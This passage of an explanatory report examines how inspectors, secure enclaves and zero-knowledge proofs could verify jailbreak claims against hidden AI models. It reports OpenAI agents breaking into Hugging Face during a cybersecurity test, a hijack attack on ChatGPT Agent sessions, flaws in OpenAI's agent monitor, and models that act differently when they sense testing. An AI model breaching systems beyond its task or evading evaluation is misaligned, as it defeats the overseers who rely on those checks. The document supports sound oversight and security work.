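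3. The inspector goes to a controlled room at the owner's offices, or logs in to a remote session. They compute the hash of version 3.3 and check it against the commitment that the owner published at release.
4. The inspector tests the model with agreed tools. These would include the grading guide, the variants that the finder held back, and a program that uses gradients to search for new ones.
5. The owner's staff read the inspector's notes and draft report before either leaves the room, and black out secrets. If the inspector objects, a third person decides.
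6. The inspector publishes the verdict, the tests behind it and a list of anything they couldn't check.

The inspector doesn't need a copy of the weights for step 4. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any process on a model without copying its parameters, so they can compute gradients or briefly retrain it. Tlaie and Farrell also describe a weaker "grey-box" level, which exposes only some of the internals, such as activations or token probabilities.

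The arrangements for an inspection depend on the claim. An inspector checking whether a model leaked a patient record has to search the training data, but can do so without taking a copy of the record. An inspector tracing a backdoor to poisoned data may need the owner to supply computing power for retraining.

The review in step 5 can easily stop someone from taking the weights out, because they are far too large to hide in a report. A training method is small enough to hide in one, so someone who understands the secrets has to read every page. Usually the owner's own staff do this, and they may also be tempted to remove whatever embarrasses the company.

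### Keeping the secrets in

Tlaie and Farrell favour inspections on the owner's premises, where the owner keeps control of the machines that hold the weights and data. In 2025 they thought this was not yet generally feasible. No international body can send inspectors into AI companies as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear sites, and governments might suspect foreign visitors of spying. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime. By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to host outside evaluators.

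A remote inspector works over a network connection, which gives thieves more points to attack. Tlaie and Farrell rate each threat by the resources it takes and how deliberate it has to be. The threats range from someone accidentally posting an access key online to a government inferring secrets from a chip's timing and power consumption.

Some of their safeguards are simple. Besides slowing the connection, the owner can give each person only the access their job requires, which limits the damage from one stolen password. Logs that nobody can alter let the owner check later who looked at what. Adding random noise to published statistics makes it harder to infer individual training records from them.

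Tlaie and Farrell also suggest recording the submitted model on a blockchain, a shared log that no participant can secretly change. They claim that this stops anyone from swapping models. It does stop a swap after submission, but an owner could submit a patched model in the first place, and the log would then record the wrong file.

Secrecy also depends on the inspector's habits. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the precautions taken by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers on that evaluation can see the model's answers. New employees practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also covers less obvious leaks,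 such as a calendar entry on the screen outside a meeting room or a bet on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR does not have access to a model can reveal information, because it narrows down which models METR might have access to.

Contracts can add penalties for leaks, but Tlaie and Farrell warn that they should not weaken protections for whistleblowers. Suppose the inspector discovers that the owner announced a fix it knew had failed. If the agreement barred the inspector from telling a regulator, the owner could use it to conceal the failure.

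### Searching OpenAI's training data for a lawsuit

Courts often deal with secret evidence by letting one side's lawyers and experts read documents that their clients may not see. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming they had copied its articles to train their models. Its lawyers needed to search OpenAI's training data for the articles.

A group of authors who had sued OpenAI in California agreed to a written protocol for a similar search in September 2024. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They couldn't bring phones or cameras into the room. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

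OpenAI provided the *Times* and the *Daily News*, which had brought its own case, with two virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger system). The publishers told the court in November 2024 that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, and the publishers said that without these the data could not be used to show where their articles had been used. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested, and said there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

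Whoever was right, the inspectors' results should not have existed only on a machine the other side controlled. For example, an inspector could keep a backup on the premises, encrypted so that neither party can open it alone.

The *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) later put these two cases, and one brought by the Center for Investigative Reporting, under the same confidentiality order. A separate order covers material marked as source code.

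A search like this can prove that an article is in the dataset. If the search doesn't find the article, the publishers have to trust that OpenAI gave them all the data. They can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce more, and the judge can punish either side for breaking the rules, but someone who reports a jailbreak without suing has no judge to ask.

### What inspectors have been allowed to see

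Government institutes test some models by agreement with the owners. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and this helped its team understand how the product was built. When the team tested the released version, it found two security flaws that at first looked harmless. By combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent, the team could take over a user's session in about half of attempts. This is good evidence that outside experts with early access can find serious vulnerabilities, although the public account comes from OpenAI.

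METR's work at OpenAI shows what limits a company may insist on when an investigation's findings could embarrass it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from their review.

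At first, the investigators also had to rely on the evidence OpenAI chose. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back each time and eventually gave them a fuller set. If they had been allowed only the two days originally planned, they would have based their conclusions on weaker evidence.

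OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't check this, but METR would risk its reputation if it were false.

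METR and Redwood had less freedom in another review that summer, when each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers were escorted and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, from which OpenAI had removed material that the reviewers had no right to disclose on their own. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the patches. The public therefore had independent confirmation of the flaws but not of the repairs.

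### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, reported that the company had started giving METR this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

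Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge. A finder whose report went to a lowest-tier evaluator would have little reason for confidence, since the company could withhold permission to publish if the attack worked.

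OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

Apollo can query intermediate versions of models and see relevant code and datasets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and it can speak only to employees OpenAI selects. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

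Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One rule he quotes could matter in a vulnerability dispute. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that version 3.3 only blocks the reported template, and OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI had refused and how that limited the conclusions. It could publish the engineer's point only if it found the filter independently.

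Employees also have to feel safe talking to inspectors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people for mishandling sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Colleagues who believe the two are likely to say less to the next inspector, even if OpenAI is right.

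### What can force an owner to open its files

Apart from the lawsuits, all these inspections happened because the owner agreed to them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026, doesn't change this because it is voluntary. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. The accord may still have had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support the commitments it made in the accord.

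Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents from a model's provider. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

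The Act also requires the people who do the checking to protect trade secrets, ask only for data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. An owner therefore can't refuse the Commission just because its weights are secret. But a finder has no right to demand an evaluation, and a single jailbreak may not be serious enough to prompt one.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Unlike an inspection prompted by a report, a regular audit would reach companies that nobody has complained about. But it might not help whoever found the weapon-instructions template unless the auditor has to examine reported vulnerabilities.

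Some companies already face compulsory inspection, though AI companies are reluctant to accept it. Tlaie and Farrell note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data. Makers of high-risk medical devices must also undergo outside checks, which often cover algorithms and training data.

### Who pays the inspector

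METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. It used about $400,000 worth of free access during the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

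An unpaid inspector can still depend on the owner, because the owner decides whether to invite them back. METR admits that during the Hugging Face investigation it knew its report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

Some made-up numbers show how much this kind of dependence can matter. Say the public thinks the fix in version 3.3 is as likely to work as not. A careful inspector passes 95% of working fixes and 10% of broken ones. If this inspector passes version 3.3, the probability that the fix works is

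$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.10}\approx 0.90$$

Another inspector, who hopes for more work from the owner, passes 60% of broken fixes, so a pass from them raises the probability that the fix works only to 61%. A fail from this inspector should still be taken seriously, because it lowers that probability to about 11%, compared with about 5% for a fail from the first inspector.

In a project separate from the embedded evaluation, METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on how quickly the company's models were improving. In November 2026, it reported that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so it had little to gain from reporting this.

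### Did the inspector test the right model?

A matching hash in step 3 doesn't show that customers get the same model. The inspector can test this by sending prompts from ordinary customer accounts, then recomputing the answers in the room with the committed weights and the server's seeds. This works only if the owner fixed the seeds in advance.

Answers given to real customers would be better evidence than answers given to test accounts, which the owner might recognise. If the owner gave 5% of customers a different model, a random sample of 60 customer answers would include at least one from that model about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But people tell chatbots private things, and Anthropic doesn't give even METR access to customer data. Without that data, the inspector has to rely on test accounts.

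The inspector must also test the whole product, including its system prompt, filters and tools. A tool such as web search might give an attacker a way in that the model alone wouldn't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

Apollo also warns about models that can detect when they are being tested, which its earlier research with OpenAI found can change their behaviour. Even if the owner is honest, a model might refuse weapon requests in an inspection room full of obvious test prompts and answer them elsewhere. The inspector should therefore compare the breach rate in the room with the rate from ordinary accounts.

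### A verdict that nobody else can rerun

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

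Both points are reasonable, but a vulnerability claim should need far less redaction. METR was judging how fast a company's research was progressing and why, and that judgment is hard to support without describing the research. An inspector who reports that reworded templates produced 23 breaches in 1,000 runs gives strong evidence against the owner's 1% ceiling and reveals almost nothing to competitors. If an owner wanted to remove those two numbers, readers would have good reason to suspect that the fix had failed.

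The inspector can also let someone else check the work later. Before the owner redacts anything, the inspector publishes a salted hash of the full report and its transcripts, and leaves a sealed copy with a court or a regulator. If a dispute arises, a second inspector can open the copy, use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it, and repeat the tests on the committed model. The public still couldn't rerun the tests, but it would no longer depend on one person's honesty or competence. Both inspectors could be wrong, though, if the owner gave them the same misleading data.

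## Can sealed hardware run the attack without exposing the model?

An enclave, a sealed part of a computer, can do much of the inspector's job. The owner and the finder agree on a test program and start it in the enclave. The owner sends in the encrypted weights, and the finder sends in the encrypted attack. The program runs the attack and outputs only the number of breaches. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program that produced that number.

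### How an enclave works

Normally, whoever operates a computer can read everything in its memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that a cloud company could abuse this position by looking at its customers' data, or by running a different program from the one a customer asked for and sending back false results.

To keep the data private, the processor creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Both can seal a whole virtual machine, so fairly ordinary software can run inside. NVIDIA has extended the protection to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation when a large model runs.

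Attestation deals with the second kind of abuse.

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program. These hashes are called measurements.
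3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for receiving encrypted data. It puts the public key in a report, along with the measurements and a random number from the user, which proves that the report is new.
4. The chip signs the report.
5. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected ones. If everything matches, the user encrypts their data with the enclave's public key and sends it.

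A measurement is only a string of digits, so the user also has to know which program it belongs to. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, anyone can build it and compare the file's hash with the measurement. Trask and colleagues note that one person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Nobody outside the manufacturer can check the chip's internal software this way, because it is secret.

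### Testing the weapon-instructions template

Suppose the owner denies that the template works on version 3.2. The two sides agree that the finder wins if 200 runs show a breach rate of at least 20%, allowing for chance.

1. They write the test program together, and each side has an expert read it. It contains the weapon requests, the number of runs and an automated grader that applies the grading guide.
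2. A cloud company starts the program in an enclave, and both sides check the attestation.
3. The owner encrypts and uploads the file *W*, which holds the weights, system prompt and settings, together with the salt *s*. The program computes *H*(*s* ‖ *W*) and stops if the result differs from the commitment *h* that the owner published at release.
4. The finder encrypts and uploads the template.
5. The program runs the template 200 times and grades the answers. It draws its random numbers inside the enclave, so neither side can pick a convenient seed.
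6. The enclave outputs one signed line and shuts down:

$$\text{Sign}\big(m,\; h,\; H(s' \,\|\, a),\; n = 200,\; k = 54\big)$$

Here *m* is the measurement of the test program, *H*(*s′* ‖ *a*) is a salted hash of the template, and *k* is the number of breaches. Anyone can check the signature, and 54 breaches in 200 runs are enough for the finder to win.

To test a fix, the program could also use gradients to tune new variants of the template to version 3.3.

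Whoever hosts the enclave can still switch it off, and if they could do so secretly, they could repeat the test until the model passed. Suppose the owner claims that the fix keeps breaches below 1%, and the test requires 299 runs without one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the model has a 5% chance of passing, but an owner who could secretly run the test 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). The finder would notice a restart, because each new enclave has a new key and the finder has to upload the variants again. The two sides should also agree beforehand that a test that ends without a result counts against the host.

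### A prototype that also covers the live service

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system much like this for safety tests. An auditor uploads the test code and data, and the model's owner uploads the weights. The enclave then signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of all three and posts it to a public log.

The prototype ran the model in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores outside it and 202 on a GPU. If each answer in the template test were 300 tokens long, 200 runs would take about nine hours in the enclave and five minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that is the ratio for processors without an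 enclave. Their listed prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. They expect a version that uses GPU enclaves to cut the extra cost to as little as five times.

To save memory, they also had to shrink the model to four bits per weight. On a general-knowledge test, the shrunken copy scored 51.4% in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. An enclave can do the shrinking itself and sign a statement that the copy came from the committed original. But the template might work more or less often on the copy, so a result for the copy doesn't settle a claim about the original.

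After the audit, the owner can also run the live service in an enclave, which is the most useful part for vulnerability claims. The enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the public log. Each answer then comes with a signature that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. This gives customers evidence that they are using the audited model, and gives finders a transcript that they can't be accused of forging. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could take such transcripts to a regulator.

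### Trials with real organisations

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between two organisations, a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. The pilot didn't hide the model's architecture, and a real owner would probably insist on hiding it.

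Two years later, Google let outsiders test one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The nonprofit AVERI supplied prompts on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The enclave combined an Intel processor with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

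The main aim was to stop test questions from leaking into future training data, but a jailbreak check needs nearly the same arrangement. AVERI received the model's answers and its staff graded them, whereas an owner that wanted to release only a count would need the grader inside the enclave.

Both sides also had secret code, which makes it hard for either to approve what the enclave runs. Trask and colleagues propose that each side redact the sensitive parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers, and none that can send data out. The evaluator doesn't learn how the model works but has some assurance that the model's code can't copy the prompts.

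The Gemini trial fell short of this design. Gemini's software used Google's own functions, which would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system from its source, because each build uses private signing keys. And Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. The trial is therefore good evidence that an owner can let outsiders test a model without giving them the weights, but weaker evidence that the owner couldn't have read the prompts.

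Similar arrangements are spreading to other fields. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical models on patients' data without exposing the data or the model's code. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

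### How much sealed GPUs slow a large model

In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep a model secret during a remote evaluation, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Enclaves can handle models of that size, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that sealing an H100 GPU slowed a language model's output by 4% to 8%. *EnclaveX* (2026) added attestation to such a setup and found that it caused no further slowdown.

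Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested much larger models on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, with and without the protection. With it, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Badly configured software increased the slowdown to 30–40% on some models.

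Most of that larger loss comes from the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one, so

$$\text{extra time per step} \approx (\text{instructions per step}) \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

In one test, a smaller model needed about 185 instructions per step, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording the instructions once and sending them as a single bundle. In a simplified test, bundling cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

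Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also slows models that need several of them. The slowdown is greater for short exchanges than for long ones. The 229-billion-parameter model ran 7.4% slower when prompts and answers were each 512 tokens long, but the difference was too small to measure with prompts of about 32,000 tokens. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, which gives a rough idea of how much longer it would take to retrain a model in an enclave to look for poisoned data.

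Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but their results broadly match the earlier ones for the H100. They used one machine with eight GPUs and didn't measure how long the enclave took to start. The largest models need many machines working together, and Trask and colleagues list sealed clusters of that kind as future work.

Even a 40% slowdown hardly matters for a single vulnerability check, which might take eight minutes instead of five. The slowdown becomes important if an owner has to run its whole service in enclaves so that customers can tell which model they are using.

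### What the signature leaves open

The signed line, like the commitment it contains, doesn't show that customers get version 3.2. Running the live service in enclaves would close this gap. Google Cloud (2026) says it has already built a platform with Apple, Intel and NVIDIA for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests on sealed servers. But many models run on other chips, and Song notes that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

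If the live service isn't sealed, the test program can make the inspector's comparison instead. It recomputes answers collected from ordinary customer accounts, and the enclave outputs only the share that match, so the verifier doesn't need to see the weights or the system prompt. The comparison still depends on the owner having fixed the seeds in advance and not having recognised the accounts.

Attestation also doesn't show that the test program is free of leaks. It identifies the program, and people still have to read the code. A small output limits the damage if they miss something. A count from 0 to 200 has 201 possible values, so it can carry at most

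$$\log_2 201 \approx 7.7\ \text{bits}$$

A finder who hid code in the program to leak 200 gigabytes of weights through the count would need about 200 billion tests. A system prompt of 1,000 characters would take only about a thousand, so the owner should also limit how many tests it allows. Data can leak in other ways too, for example if the time a test takes depends on a secret.

Careful review takes a lot of work. When NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute service, ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. Their review excluded the AMD-based platform that provides the enclaves. A 200-run test program would be far smaller than that service, but the operating system and the model-serving software beneath it also need checking. Reviewers can reuse that work if later tests run on the same software.

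The signature doesn't make the scoring rule fair either. An enclave will run whatever grader it is given, even one that misses breaches written in Spanish. In an ordinary test, somebody can catch grading mistakes by reading the answers marked as breaches, but this is impossible if only the count leaves the enclave. Both sides should therefore try the grader beforehand on answers from a public model. They could also have the enclave send a random sample of the real answers to a bound inspector.

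The test may also leave out part of the product. Enclave software usually blocks outgoing messages to stop leaks, so a chatbot in the enclave can't search the web. If the reported attack depends on a malicious web page, the program needs a stored copy of the page and a simulated search tool, and the reliability of the result depends on how closely the simulation matches the real tool.

### Breaking the seal

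In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the *TEE.fail* attack. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device cost less than $1,000 in ordinary parts and worked against both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. According to SC Media, the attack exploits the chips' deterministic memory encryption. The same data written to the same place always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can spot repetitions and work out secrets from them.

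In some cases, the secrets included the keys that sign attestations, even on fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass for an enclave. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, because it relies on the processor's enclave. SecurityWeek reports that two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older type of memory.

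Intel and AMD responded with security advisories, but SC Media says neither plans a fix. Trask and colleagues still wrote a year later that a cloud company could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory, but that claim is too strong after TEE.fail.

Manufacturers can fix some other flaws with an update. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists one that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD chips checked their internal software. An attacker could use it to load a malicious version. Attestation reports include the version of this software, so a user can refuse to send data to a machine without the update. The same blog lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted a model's weights by watching encrypted memory.

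These attacks mostly help whoever controls the machine.

| Host | What the host could do with a broken enclave | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Read the finder's template, or sign a false count such as 0 in 200 | The finder and the public |
| The finder | Copy the weights, or sign an inflated count | The owner |
| An independent cloud company | Any of these, for itself or for someone who pays it | Either side |

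When the owner hosts the test on its own premises, TEE.fail mainly threatens the finder, because the owner already has the weights but could use the attack to forge the verdict. Tlaie and Farrell judged that only the best-resourced governments would attempt attacks that infer secrets from hardware signals. TEE.fail costs under $1,000, which puts it within reach of any company that has its own servers.

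Moving the test to an independent cloud doesn't completely solve the problem. An owner could buy a server of the same type, extract its signing key and present an ordinary computer as the cloud's enclave. To prevent this, the finder needs a list of the chips in the cloud company's data centre and must check that the attestation came from one of them.

### Who must be trusted

The chip makers have to be honest and competent, because anyone with the keys behind their certificates could vouch for a fake enclave. With a sealed GPU, that means NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that a forger would have to break all of it to make the results agree. But the owner would have to load the weights into every machine, and a flaw in any machine could expose them. Using several makers' hardware makes sense if the owner fears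 a false verdict more than theft of the model.

The program's reviewers have to be good enough to find a leak or an unfair grader. Each side can choose its own reviewer. The public can also choose reviewers if the code is published, but may have to rely on the two sides' reviewers if parts of the code are secret.

The host is now the biggest concern. Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves are safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. TEE.fail means that the cloud company may not need the chip maker's help to break into one. The weapon-instructions test should therefore run in a data centre that neither the owner nor the finder controls, with guards or cameras that would reveal anyone tampering with the server. A neutral host may be hard to find, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds and all three develop AI models.

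## Can a cryptographic proof show that an attack works on a hidden model?

A cryptographic proof can show that an attack works on a hidden model if the owner is willing to make the proof. The owner runs the attack on its own computers and publishes the model's answer with a zero-knowledge proof, a file showing that the answer came from the model the owner committed to. Anyone can check the file, even years later, without seeing the weights or trusting an inspector, a chip maker or a cloud company. But proofs take a lot of computing, and most proof systems work on a whole-number approximation of the model that customers use.

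### What a proof guarantees

The party that knows the secret is called the prover, which here means the owner. A zero-knowledge proof system needs three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts the proof.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, even a cheating prover has almost no chance of getting the verifier to accept.
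- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the secret.

It may seem impossible to catch a false statement about billions of multiplications without redoing them. Many proof systems manage it by turning the calculation into a claim that two polynomials are equal, then comparing them at a random point. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 agree when *x* is 1 or 2 and nowhere else. Someone who picks *x* at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 has only a 2 in 1,000 chance of mistaking one for the other. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so with *N* points to choose from,

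$$\Pr[\text{a false claim passes}] \le \frac{d}{N}$$

Real systems choose from far more points and make many such comparisons. The prover supplies the polynomials' values at each random point, with evidence that they match the commitment. A zero-knowledge system also mixes random numbers into everything it reveals, so that no one can learn anything about the weights from these values.

The prover can derive the points without the verifier present by hashing everything it has written so far, which makes them unpredictable. A cheating prover could still change something and try again, so each attempt must have a tiny chance of success. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates a chance of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the proof system of that name. At that rate, 2⁶⁴ attempts would together have about a 1 in 550 billion chance of success.

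### The statement to prove

For one run of the weapon-instructions template, the owner has to prove that there exist a file *W* and a salt *s* such that

$$H(s\,\|\,W)=h,\qquad A(W,x,r)=y,\qquad V(y)=1$$

*W* holds the weights and the system prompt, and *h* is the commitment the owner published at release. *A* is the architecture, *x* is the template with a weapon request filled in, *r* is the seed that fixes the model's random draws, and *y* is the answer. *V*(*y*) = 1 means the answer breaks the rule. Only *W* and *s* are secret.

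Because *y* is public, people can judge for themselves whether it breaks the rule, so the proof needs to cover only the first two conditions. If the template or the answer also had to stay secret, the proof would hide it along with the weights. Cheesecloth, a proof system for flaws in ordinary software, similarly hides the input that triggers a flaw.

A hash is far shorter than a file of weights, so an enormous number of possible files share every hash, even though nobody can find two files that do. Whatever answer you choose, some file with the hash *h* would probably give it. Song points out that proving only that such a file exists would therefore be worthless, and that the system must show that the prover actually has one. Cryptographers call this stronger property knowledge soundness.

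### From commitment to check

1. *Commitment.* The owner commits to version 3.2 in a form that lets it later prove facts about the weights without handing over the file. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes for a model with 400 billion parameters, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
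2. *Circuit.* Engineers rewrite the model as a fixed list of equations, called a circuit. Multiplications and additions translate directly. For other functions, the circuit looks up the result in a public table.
3. *Run.* The owner runs the template through the circuit and records every intermediate number.
4. *Proof.* The owner's software produces a proof that the recorded numbers satisfy all the equations and that the weights among them match the commitment.
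5. *Check.* The verifier runs a small program on the proof, the commitment, the template, the seed and the answer. It accepts or rejects.

A simple model might multiply two inputs by two hidden weights, add the results and replace any negative total with zero. If the weights are 3 and −2 and the inputs are 4 and 5, the circuit contains the products 12 and −10, their sum 2 and the output 2. The verifier sees only the inputs, the output and the proof, but can still deduce that four times the first weight plus five times the second equals 2, because zero knowledge hides only what the output doesn't already reveal.

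Engineers also have to account for the proof's modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. With a prime of 13, the numbers 15 and 2 would count as the same, and a dishonest model owner could substitute one for the other. Solberg uses a prime of about two billion and sets bounds on every equation so that no true value can reach it. Someone has to check these bounds and confirm that the circuit describes the named architecture, just as someone has to read an enclave's test program.

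### Proving a test score

To establish a success rate, the owner has to prove the results of many runs. South and colleagues built a system for this in 2024 using ezkl, a toolkit that converts models from a common file format into circuits. The owner makes a proof for each test question, and every proof includes the same hash of the weights. Together, the proofs show that one fixed model produced all the answers.

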